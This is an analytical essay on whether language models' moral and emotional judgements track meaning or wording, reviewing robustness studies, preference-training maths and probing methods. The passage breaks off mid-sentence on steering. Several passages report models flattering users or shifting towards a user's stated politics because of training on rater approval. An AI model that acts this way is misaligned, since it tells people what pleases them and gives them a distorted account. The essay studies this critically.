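Bender and Koller argue that A is pleased with the octopus's reply about the catapult because A supplies all of its meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extend this point to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. People understand each other by automatically building a partial picture of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when they don't know a text's author. Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model has no communicative intent and no "model of the reader's state of mind". They call it a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together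 sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms usually combine. In their view, its text seems coherent because readers are good at finding coherence.

This explains fairly well how a model could move people without having learned what moves them. Someone whose dog has died brings fourteen years of memories to the conversation, so a few conventional phrases may be enough. The explanation works less well when the reader can't supply what is missing, as in an invented story about strangers, where the events have to make sense together.

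In a popular version of the argument, Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, told IBM Think in *The AI ethics illusion* that models predict the most plausible continuation of a prompt and that "What we are seeing is not moral reasoning". Sofroniew and colleagues start from the same fact about prediction and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The training objective requires a model to predict text but doesn't specify what the model has to learn to do that well.

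Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue from how machine learning generalises. A trained system can usually handle new cases that resemble its training data. For a language model, they say, resemblance means similar sequences of tokens, so nothing guarantees a humanlike response to a text with familiar wording and an unfamiliar meaning. They note that most language models have treated "good" and "bad" as very similar, although they are opposites. They think training on human ratings leaves the problem in place, since the model still receives everything as tokens. (They also tested the prediction by rewording moral scenarios slightly so that the meaning changed.)

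However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the form of the input. "The test came back positive" and "The test came back negative" differ by one word, but people write very different things after them. A model that treated the two sentences alike would predict the following text badly, so training leads it to represent them differently. The argument still gives a reason for caution about unfamiliar texts. If training never penalised a particular confusion, the model may still have it, and a polished answer to a well-known dilemma won't reveal it.

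Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, tested whether language models reproduce the moral language associated with political groups. GPT-3 and similar models were given a scenario, a political identity and a verdict, and asked to write a justification. They tended to use more words associated with care and fairness when the prompt said "liberal", and more words associated with loyalty, authority and sanctity when it said "conservative". Of 60 average effects, covering five foundations, four models and three word lists, 49 went in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts. The other 11 were all smaller than one point.

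Simmons calls this ability to reproduce a social group's moral biases "moral mimicry". Others often use the term for telling users what they want to hear, and Yu and colleagues describe it as adapting to "a prompter's perceived identity". Simmons calls adjusting to the user's own politics sycophancy, whereas moral mimicry is writing as a liberal or a conservative because the prompt names one. The result still counts against the idea that a model's moral language expresses a settled view, since the same model will justify the same verdict in liberal or conservative language. Simmons measured that language by counting words, so the result doesn't show whether the justifications were any good.

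### Why fiction might be hard to learn

Elkins's "AI-Fiction Paradox" is that models train on huge amounts of fiction and still struggle to write it. This would be surprising if prediction taught the structure of stories. Elkins identifies three features of fiction that should be difficult for a text predictor.

One difficulty is narrative causation. Events in a good plot are surprising when they happen but seem inevitable afterwards. Elizabeth and Darcy dislike each other at the start of *Pride and Prejudice*, and by the end the reader can see how well they suit each other. Another difficulty is what Elkins calls informational revaluation. When a casual dinner guest in a mystery turns out to be the killer, a detail that looked like background becomes the most important one in the chapter, although the text hasn't changed. The last difficulty is emotional architecture. Feeling has to build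 through the words, sentences, scenes and whole arc together, and the prose may need to start preparing for a climax long before it arrives.

Elkins blames current architectures. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that generates text from left to right. Elkins argues that a transformer can't work backwards from an ending or revise the importance it gave to an earlier detail.

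This seems too strong. The probability of a whole text is exactly the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model that predicted finished novels perfectly would therefore write early chapters that prepare for the ending as often as those in real novels do, even though it wrote one token at a time. A transformer also recalculates its attention to earlier text for each new token. The stored record of the dinner party doesn't change, but the model can begin to attend to it heavily once a body appears in the story.

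The training objective gives a better reason to expect trouble. Training averages the loss over every token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, knowing who the killer is might improve the prediction of a few hundred, while knowing how English sentences usually go improves nearly all of them. Learning local fluency therefore reduces the loss soonest and by the most, and a model with limited capacity could learn to sound like a novelist well before it learns to plot like one. The paradox is thus a reason to expect models to learn story structure late and incompletely, especially over long distances, but it doesn't show that prediction can't teach it.

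### Training on approval

A finished assistant's comforting replies may instead come from preference training. If raters prefer replies that move or flatter them, training selects for that effect directly.

Many preference-training methods reward answers with a high predicted rating, $r$, while penalising the model for drifting away from the version it started as. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, the ideal result of this compromise is

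$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model gives a consoling reply to one request in a hundred, and that raters score such replies $5\beta$ higher than the rest. Their odds rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, from 1:99 to about 3:2, so the model now consoles people 60 per cent of the time.

The raters did cause this change, but the formula can only multiply probabilities that the starting model already assigns. A reply that the starting model would never give stays at zero, so some earlier stage must have made the consoling reply possible. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and over many rounds a model may learn things that it could hardly do at the start.

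Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the relation between the stages similarly in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A model that comforts Dana is then roughly like a kind character in a story. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the idea, the company is less confident about whether later training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, and it worries that longer and more intensive later training will make models less like characters. If so, the approval explanation would matter more as developers put more effort into the later stages.

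Approval has one clear advantage over prediction as an explanation because it involves a reader's reaction. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text accompanied by extra information, such as dialogue with records of whether the communication succeeded, including signals like emotional stress. A human rating is a crude record of the same kind, so their argument has much less force against an assistant that has learned from ratings than against a base model. Schröder and colleagues would disagree, because the model receives the ratings as training on token sequences. But a rating carries information about a person's reaction whatever format the text is in.

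Raters' approval may be a poor guide to what moves people. A rater comparing two short answers will probably reward one that is pleasant and clear, and has little reason to reward one that is upsetting for good artistic reasons. Elkins thinks that training on human feedback has suppressed the conflict and tension that stories need. As evidence, Elkins recalls livelier results from early experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and quotes a reviewer who found an "eerie placidity" in a largely AI-written novel of 2023. The early and later results aren't directly comparable, because the early experiments trained models on particular authors, while the later studies mostly gave generic prompts to chat assistants. Even so, the evidence suggests that training on raters' approval explains consoling and flattering text much better than it explains tragedy.

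Training for approval could also produce text that sounds convincing but has little judgement behind it. Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether models go through something like the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, or whether alignment training gives them text that only resembles mature moral judgement. The worry is reasonable because raters can reward only the text they see, and a hurried rater might well prefer a reply that sounds wise and balanced even though it confuses Mark with Dana.

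### How far the explanations compete

Learned structure and surface imitation explain what a model has learned, while approval explains where it learned it, so the explanations can combine in any way. Raters who penalise replies that comfort the wrong person would be teaching structure, and a base model that had absorbed only the vocabulary of grief would have learned surface imitation from pretraining. Kasat and colleagues' worry combines approval with surface imitation. Marks and colleagues attribute the model's knowledge of people mostly to pretraining, and the choice of which character shows that knowledge to later training.

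Imitation and structure don't exclude each other either. To write as a conservative about thousands of unfamiliar scenarios, a model needs some idea of which concern a conservative would raise about each one. Likewise, a comedian who can improvise as the prime minister on a new topic has learned something about the prime minister's opinions as well as the voice. Simmons found that a GPT-3.5 model matched its moral vocabulary to the scenario, for example by using more care words when care was at stake, though its choices differed from the human consensus more than an individual person's did. Simmons draws on the view that one model can simulate many identities. Andreas's encyclopedia example illustrates the same view, since the network doesn't believe the propositions in A but can write like someone who does.

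Saying that "the model is only imitating" settles very little until someone specifies what it imitates. The narrower claim that does compete with learned structure is that the model's output depends on wording, and that it gets the structure right only when the wording reveals it.

Bender and Koller's argument conflicts with learned structure less than it seems to. They deny that semantic dependency graphs, which show roughly who does what to whom in a sentence, amount to meaning, but they say that a system could perhaps learn them from form alone. Who harms whom is this kind of information, so a model could learn many of the structural features that affect readers and still lack meaning in their sense. This also weakens Yu and colleagues' reply to the "stochastic parrots" charge. Separate internal directions for care and loyalty are hard to reconcile with haphazard stitching, but they don't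 provide the connection between words and people's intentions or the world that Bender and Koller find missing.

Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate from unpaired text in two languages. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could likewise say that writing a moving story doesn't require understanding. That position is coherent, but no story a model writes could count against it, so it is more useful to ask which features of a text the model relies on.

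Another possible explanation is that a model may have only a compact statistical summary of which texts make people angry and which make them cry. Whether that summary counts as structure depends on which features of the texts it uses. The finding that each moral-emotional word goes with about 12 per cent more retweets is entirely about wording. The rule that people blame an agent who intentionally harms a vulnerable victim is just as compact, but it is about who does what to whom. A model that had learned and applied this rule would predict that people blame Mark, whether the text about him was in slang or in the prose of a personnel file. It would then have learned a structural feature, whether or not it has anything resembling pity. The rule is no less structural for being statistical, since psychologists also arrived at it by studying how people react.

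Much of the behaviour cited in this debate fits all three explanations. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious political topics and varied the terms, for instance "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for seven open-weight models, and in 4.2 per cent for three closed ones. Models also moved towards the user's politics when the prompt stated them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that the effect of terms may come from associations in the training data and the movement towards the user from preference training, but they say their design can't isolate the causes. Even the effect of terms isn't clearly a surface effect, because, as they acknowledge, the paired phrases don't always mean the same thing. A careful human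 reader might respond to the difference too.

Good answers are therefore not enough to choose between the explanations. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities reached a related conclusion about moral competence in a *Nature* paper. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they want evaluations to show how and why a model responds to a moral scenario.

### Questions that divide them

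The table gives each explanation in a fairly pure form. "Open" means that the explanation doesn't commit its holder to an answer.

| Question | Learned structure | Surface imitation | Training on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the events stay the same and the wording changes, does the model's verdict stay the same? | Mostly | No, it moves with the wording | Open |
| If a small edit reverses who harmed whom, does the verdict reverse? | Yes | Often not | Open, but likelier where raters would notice a mistake |
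| Does a base model already make these distinctions? | Yes | Only where vocabulary gives them away | No, or weakly |
| Does removing an internal direction for harm to a victim change the verdict, even when the wording is neutral? | Yes | No | Open |
| If groups of raters with opposite tastes train copies of one base model, what differs? | How often each copy uses a pattern, but hardly what it can recognise | Mainly vocabulary and tone | Which patterns each copy has at all |
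| What does the model write best? | Whatever human writing contains plenty of, including tragedy | Short texts of a familiar kind | Text that pleases on a first reading, such as comfort and agreement |
| If someone rewrites the model's moving story in flat prose, does it still move readers? | To a large extent | Hardly | Open |

The approval column has the most open entries because approval could have rewarded either structure or surface features. The approval explanation's clearest predictions are about the base model and the two groups of raters. It would count against this explanation if a base model could reliably tell the two sides of a quarrel apart when the wording was neutral, unless its pretraining text included instruction data.

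The small edit is the hardest test of the learned-structure explanation. If a model tracks who harmed whom, swapping two names should be enough to change its judgment, and a five-sentence story is too short for length to explain a failure. Surface imitation faces its hardest test in the flat rewrite, which removes the wording that is supposed to move readers. Only human readers can show whether the rewritten story still moves them.

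## Whether model judgements follow meaning or wording

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared the moral ratings of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, with people's. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the researchers first gave the model 16 example scenarios. It then rated 464 others, and its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

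A high correlation with human ratings doesn't mean that a model's ratings match them. The correlation doesn't change if one side's ratings are all twice as extreme. It will also be high whenever both sides agree on which acts are good and which are bad, as long as the list has plenty of each. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlation was again high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps between model and human ratings in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

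The 464 scenarios also came from published psychology studies, so GPT-3.5's training text may have included them or similar ones. A better test is to change a scenario and see whether the model's judgement changes when it should.

### Small edits that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words, in one case by altering a single letter. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly gave each person either the original or the reworded items. People rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

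GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR did the same task. CENTAUR is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further to predict how people behave, using about ten million human responses from 160 experiments. The instructions for both people and models stated that surprising words were not errors.

| Original act → reworded act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
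| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
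| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

GPT-4o-mini's average stayed on the same side of zero for all 30 items, while people's average crossed zero on eight of them. The model rated running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one.

| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Correlation of own ratings before and after rewording | Average change per item |
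|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |

On the original items, people's average ratings form two tight clusters, with 16 good acts between 2.40 and 3.40 and 14 bad ones between −3.49 and −1.96. A rater who only sorted the acts correctly into "good" and "bad" would therefore correlate with people's ratings at 0.99. If that rater gave the same 30 answers after the items were reworded, the correlation with people's new ratings would be 0.52. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the new ratings was 0.53, about the same as repeating the old labels would give.

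Llama and CENTAUR did somewhat better, and CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made no visible difference. With only 30 items, the gap between their consistency (0.80 and 0.83) and people's (0.54) wasn't statistically significant after correction. But a separate test, which fitted one regression line to people's judgements and another to each model's, showed that the rewording affected both models' judgements differently from people's.

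Some of the reworded items are odd. One has a man stopping his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and another has someone closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed widely about such items, so an average near zero may partly reflect confusion. People probably missed some edits too, since helping a wheelchair user *into* a busy intersection still averaged 1.76. "Shave" might also look like a typo for "shame", although the instructions ruled that out. These problems don't excuse the answers to the items about the prisoners, the briefcase and the marathon, because those items are ordinary sentences with one obvious meaning.

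The result is what one would expect from surface imitation. It is strong evidence about GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, but weaker evidence about language models in general. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Few of the edits swap the offender and the victim, the change that would matter most in a quarrel like Dana and Mark's.

### The same quarrel, told differently

The opposite test keeps the events the same and changes how they are told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) does this with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) gave 129,156 verdicts on these versions, choosing each time between five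 options: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

Three of the 11 were "surface" edits, which deleted a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. They flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Two others were point-of-view rewrites, which flipped 24.3 per cent. The surface edits keep nearly all of the narrator's words, so they hardly change vocabulary or register. Their low flip rate shows that irrelevant details don't matter much, but not that verdicts are independent of wording.

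Models sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so some of these flips would have happened without any edit. To estimate how many, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict on each unaltered post three times. The share of posts on which the three verdicts differed ranged from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek, and they conclude that the flips after surface edits are largely within this noise.

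However, their noise floor and their flip rate measure different things. A flip compares one new verdict with the most common of the three old ones, whereas the noise floor gives three verdicts the chance to disagree. Suppose that on some post a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. Three verdicts fail to be unanimous with probability

$$3p(1-p),$$

while a fourth verdict on the same text differs from the majority of those three with probability

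$$p(1-p)\,[1+4p(1-p)].$$

Since $4p(1-p)$ is never more than 1, repetition alone should produce flips at between one third and two thirds of the published noise floor.

| Model | Published noise floor | Flips expected from repetition | Surface edits | Point-of-view rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
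| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

By this calculation, the surface edits have a small effect of their own on every model except perhaps DeepSeek. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the effect exceeds even the published floor.

The point-of-view rewrites flipped far more verdicts than noise would explain, however one calculates it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva scored the surface edits in the same way, so those edits can serve as a control, and the rewrites flipped about 17 percentage points more verdicts than the surface edits. Some flips would not matter to the narrator, such as those from "you are at fault" to "everyone is". About 55 per cent of the flips from the rewrites changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which is roughly 13 per cent of all verdicts on the rewrites. More of these changes went against the narrator (1,852) than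 in the narrator's favour (1,254).

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this to mean that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative. Point of view is part of a story's structure, so if they are right, the result would support the idea that models learn structure. Responding to point of view would also be quite human, as Dana's own account of her quarrel suggests.

But the rewrites changed much more than perspective. One of the two kept the original posts' first person but removed the forum's slang and abbreviations and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?". It still flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts. The third-person rewrite, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3 per cent. Changing "I" to "the main person" therefore seems to account for only about six percentage points, and some of those may come from the neutral prose that the third-person instructions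 also asked for.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the question along with the text. For the original posts, they named the forum in the prompt and asked for its abbreviations, such as NTA for "Not the Asshole". For the rewrites, they presented an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault". A model trained on a lot of Reddit text could use the forum's name and jargon to predict the forum's verdict. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.6 per cent of comments on posts from the same forum either condemn or clear the poster, so very few blame everyone or no one. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the forum cues, the models' verdicts moved towards those two rare answers, as one would expect if the models had partly been imitating Reddit.

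Human verdicts on the rewrites would help to choose between these readings, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't collect any. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 altered posts they checked kept the core conflict. Russo and colleagues, who also stripped the forum language from Reddit dilemmas, gave the originals to one group of people and the retellings to another. The groups agreed 86 to 92 per cent of the time on matters such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. This suggests that such retellings preserve the facts, but people who know the same facts can still feel differently about Dana. So it isn't clear whether retellings sway models more than they sway people.

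Six further alterations each added a single sentence meant to move the verdict, and these flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. A system that only matched words would probably have produced a verdict in the man's favour. Human readers may well be suspicious of such a sentence too, but confirming this would again require human verdicts.

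Flips were most common on posts where the model's answers already varied. Russo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas. The share of GPT verdicts that approved of the narrator's conduct differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Models matched people well when people were nearly unanimous, but the gap grew to about 34 points when people were evenly split. People are close to unanimous on many of the scenarios psychologists often use, which is probably part of the reason for the 0.95.

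### Changing the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for verdicts on 100 unaltered posts. Asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, flipped 22.5 per cent overall and 39 per cent for GPT-4.1. Sending only the post, without instructions, flipped 55 per cent.

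They conclude that the format of the question matters more than any change they made to the story. Their main evidence is the 55 per cent figure, which is shaky. The models replied to the bare posts with free-form advice, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the replies into the five verdicts. In a check on 59 replies, it agreed with one human reader 47.5 per cent of the time and with the other 55.9 per cent, while the two readers agreed with each other 67.8 per cent of the time. Some of the flips must therefore be sorting errors. GPT-4.1-mini was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

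There is still a real change. When nobody asked for a judgement, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2 per cent to 9.2 per cent, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. They seem to act as judges mainly when asked for a verdict.

The figures of 22 to 23 per cent don't depend on the sorting, but they aren't directly comparable with the 24.3 per cent for point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts in the format experiment, which gives extra weight to "everyone" and "no one", the least stable verdicts. In the full collection, the order of verdict and explanation might well matter less than the retelling.

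Letting a model reason at length before it answers hardly makes its verdicts more consistent across formats. Extended reasoning raised the share of posts on which all three structured formats produced the same verdict by 1.4 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.7 for DeepSeek, compared with their versions without it.

Even the names of the options can affect a model's moral judgements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences. The original experiment had also distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the two labels, so a model biased towards the label "Case 1" could seem to favour people by age or social status.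 In cases without a real dilemma, though, models were accurate whatever the format.

### When people see the same changes

A fair comparison averages over question formats and shows people the same altered texts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, came close to doing both. They wrote up to three variants of each of 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variant spells out the benefit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), one adds vivid suffering ("terrified screams"), and one turns the strangers into "your family". They gave each text to each of 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options.

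Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people also moved in that direction, by amounts within the same range:

| Variant | Shift among people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The victims are family | 12.2 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 |
| The benefit is explicit | 8.3 |

Most models had the opposite priorities and responded most to the explicit benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models in the study, was among the exceptions.

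Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models and people shifted on the same dilemmas. For the best-matched model from each of six providers, they report one correlation for each of the three variants. Of these 18 correlations, 17 are positive, but only three are above 0.45, roughly the level needed to rule out chance with 20 dilemmas. Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not always follow their shifts more closely. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the originals and a small model called OpenHermes on only 35 per cent, but OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely for two of the three variants.

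This is modest evidence that morally relevant changes shift models' judgements in roughly the same direction as people's. The test also targets structure more than most studies do, because changing hostages into relatives alters who is at risk but leaves nearly all the wording intact. But twenty dilemmas are too few to show how closely the models match people.

Models can also reach the human verdict with a different picture of the people involved. In Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) judged a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the comparison with the smaller group, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character across the four situations correlated with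 people's at 0.90 to 0.95. (Four averages are very few. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 while rating silence and going to the press almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 out of 6.)

People and the models differed over why the doctor spoke up. People who read that the doctor had reported the fraud rated the doctor's desire to help others about the same as people who read that the doctor had stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 on the six-point scale). For the models, the difference ranged from +0.65 to +3.52. People also rated the doctor 0.66 points more hostile after a report, while the models' ratings changed by between −0.38 and +0.49 points. So people seem to think that a whistleblower can do the right thing partly out of spite, while the models mostly describe a kinder person. Wu and Dreher say they can't tell from their data why the models differ from people. Training text, later training and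 the way models use rating scales are all possible causes.

Models also give a narrower range of reasons than people do. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in explanations of Reddit verdicts into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions. A model that had learned how people judge each other should also have learned the variety of their reasons, but these models express only some of it.

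### Suspense and surprise

Matlin and colleagues ran a similar test by repeating the four suspense studies with ten models, from Llama 2 7B to DeepSeek-V3, in place of people. They kept the original instructions and rating scales, and where the original study had divided a story into segments, the models read the segments in order.

The models do well when judged only on whether they can tell if a passage is suspenseful, meaning above the middle of the scale. They agreed with people about every James Bond excerpt, but people had rated all of those excerpts above the middle, so a model that called everything suspenseful would have got a perfect score. On two stories with more segments, Llama 2 7B seems to have called almost every segment suspenseful, judging by its reported scores, and it agreed with people on 68 and 83 per cent of segments. The ten models averaged 69 and 81 per cent.

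The models' exact ratings often differed a lot from people's. They were better at telling whether suspense was rising or falling from one segment to the next, but much less reliable at the turning points. They also missed passages that were suspenseful only because of what had come before. For example, a man pulling a stone out of a wheel is alarming only if the reader remembers the bomb from earlier in the story. Adding "in relation to the storyline so far" to the question made no significant difference.

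Matlin and colleagues then damaged the texts in 11 ways. They swapped words, shuffled sentences, replaced words with their opposites, inserted typing errors and irrelevant phrases, changed the characters' names, and shifted each letter three places along the alphabet. Most of these changes moved the models' average rating by less than one point. The researchers had expected human ratings to fall, and they conclude that models don't process suspense as people do.

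No people read the altered texts, so the expected fall in human ratings is an assumption, and a poor one for several of the alterations. Replacing a few words with synonyms or renaming the hero should leave a story about as suspenseful as before, so its rating should stay about the same. For the cipher, the prompt told the models how to decode the text.

Shuffling a story's sentences is a more revealing test because it keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order of events. If a model rates a shuffled thriller as suspenseful as the original, it is probably responding to words like "gun" and "footsteps". It might also be recognizing the kind of story and rating how suspenseful such stories usually are. Either way, its rating doesn't depend on the delayed outcome that makes people anxious.

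Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, took a different approach and never asked the model for a rating. They revealed two stories to Llama 3.1 8B one word at a time. At each word the model wrote 30 continuations of a fixed length, and the researchers compared its activations for these with its activations for the real continuation. If $\hat{e}$ is the average for the predicted text and $e$ the value for the real text, the model's surprise is

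$$1 - \cos(\hat{e}, e),$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. They averaged this over each event in the story. Meanwhile, 30 people per story moved a slider to show how surprised they were as they listened.

With continuations of 20 words, the model's surprise correlated with people's at 0.38 in one story and 0.69 in the other. With continuations of a single word, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.46, so in the second story people tended to be less surprised by events whose individual words were harder for the model to predict. The model's surprise therefore reflected expectations about the next sentence or so that it shared with people, not just unusual words.

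Zhang and colleagues also used brain scans of 22 other people listening to the first story. A pattern of brain activity that predicts surprise in an unrelated learning task correlated at about 0.32 with the model's surprise for continuations of 10 and 20 words, but not reliably for 1 or 30. The results come from two stories with 97 events in total, and a correlation of 0.38 leaves about 85 per cent of the variation unexplained. An abrupt change of topic could also raise both human surprise and the model's without any deeper similarity between them.

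The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Matlin and colleagues asked models to rate a feeling numerically, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the predictions a language model makes anyway. Matlin and colleagues cite earlier work by Wilmot and Keller, who computed how much each step of a short story reduced a model's uncertainty about what would follow, and found that this predicted human suspense ratings well. A model's predictions may therefore contain more information about how a story affects people than its stated ratings do. That would support the learned-structure explanation, at least over short distances, and would be a reason not to rely only on models' answers.

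### Predicting what people will feel

Asking a model to predict human reactions is a more direct test of whether it knows what moves people. *Emotionally Aligned?*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, used 11 short vignettes that 106 people had already rated for emotion. For seven basic emotions, including joy, fear and shame, four models' predictions explained 60 to 68 per cent of the variation in the strength of people's ratings.

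Anxiety, despair, irritation and rage were harder to tell apart. The same four models explained only 18 to 37 per cent of the variation, although GPT-4o reached 61 per cent. When GPT-4o had to choose a single label for each of these vignettes, its choices explained none of the variation in people's choices. Only four vignettes covered these emotions, so one unusual vignette could change the figures substantially. The vignettes also describe situations such as an irreversible failure after a lot of effort, so "despair" may be the emotion depicted rather than the one the reader feels.

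Other researchers have asked models to forecast the results of whole experiments, such as how much a message will change the average person's answer. Models have some success at this, but they overestimate the effects. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes how Hewitt and colleagues had to adjust models' forecasts downwards. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison across 156 experiments in psychology and management in which models also often made effects too large. The models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another.

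The effect of a morally framed message can depend a great deal on the audience and the topic. A model could know that sad stories about children raise money and still judge poorly which readers a particular story will move.

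## Moral and emotional concepts inside the model

A model's answers are an imperfect guide to what it has learned, because even the format of a question can change them. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activations. They have found directions in the activations that correspond to care, loyalty, sadness, fear and many other concepts, but how much each finding shows depends on how they calculated the direction.

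### From two sets of texts to a direction

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose a model's activations contained only three, and it processed two texts about violations of care and two about breaches of etiquette.

| Text | Activation at the last token | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Care 1 | (5, 5, 1) | 7.0 |
| Care 2 | (3, 7, 3) | 7.4 |
| Etiquette 1 | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 |
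| Etiquette 2 | (0, 3, 1) | 2.4 |

The care texts average (4, 6, 2) and the etiquette texts average (1, 2, 2). Subtracting one average from the other gives (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length one is

$$v = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0).$$

Each score in the table is the dot product $v \cdot h$. For the first text, the score is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$.

A new text with activation $h = (3, 4, 9)$ scores 5.0. This is just above 4.7, the midpoint between the two average scores, so a probe with its threshold there would classify it as a care text. The two sets had the same average in the third position, so the 9 doesn't affect the score, even if it is the most distinctive thing about the text.

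Steering with strength $\alpha = 2$ gives

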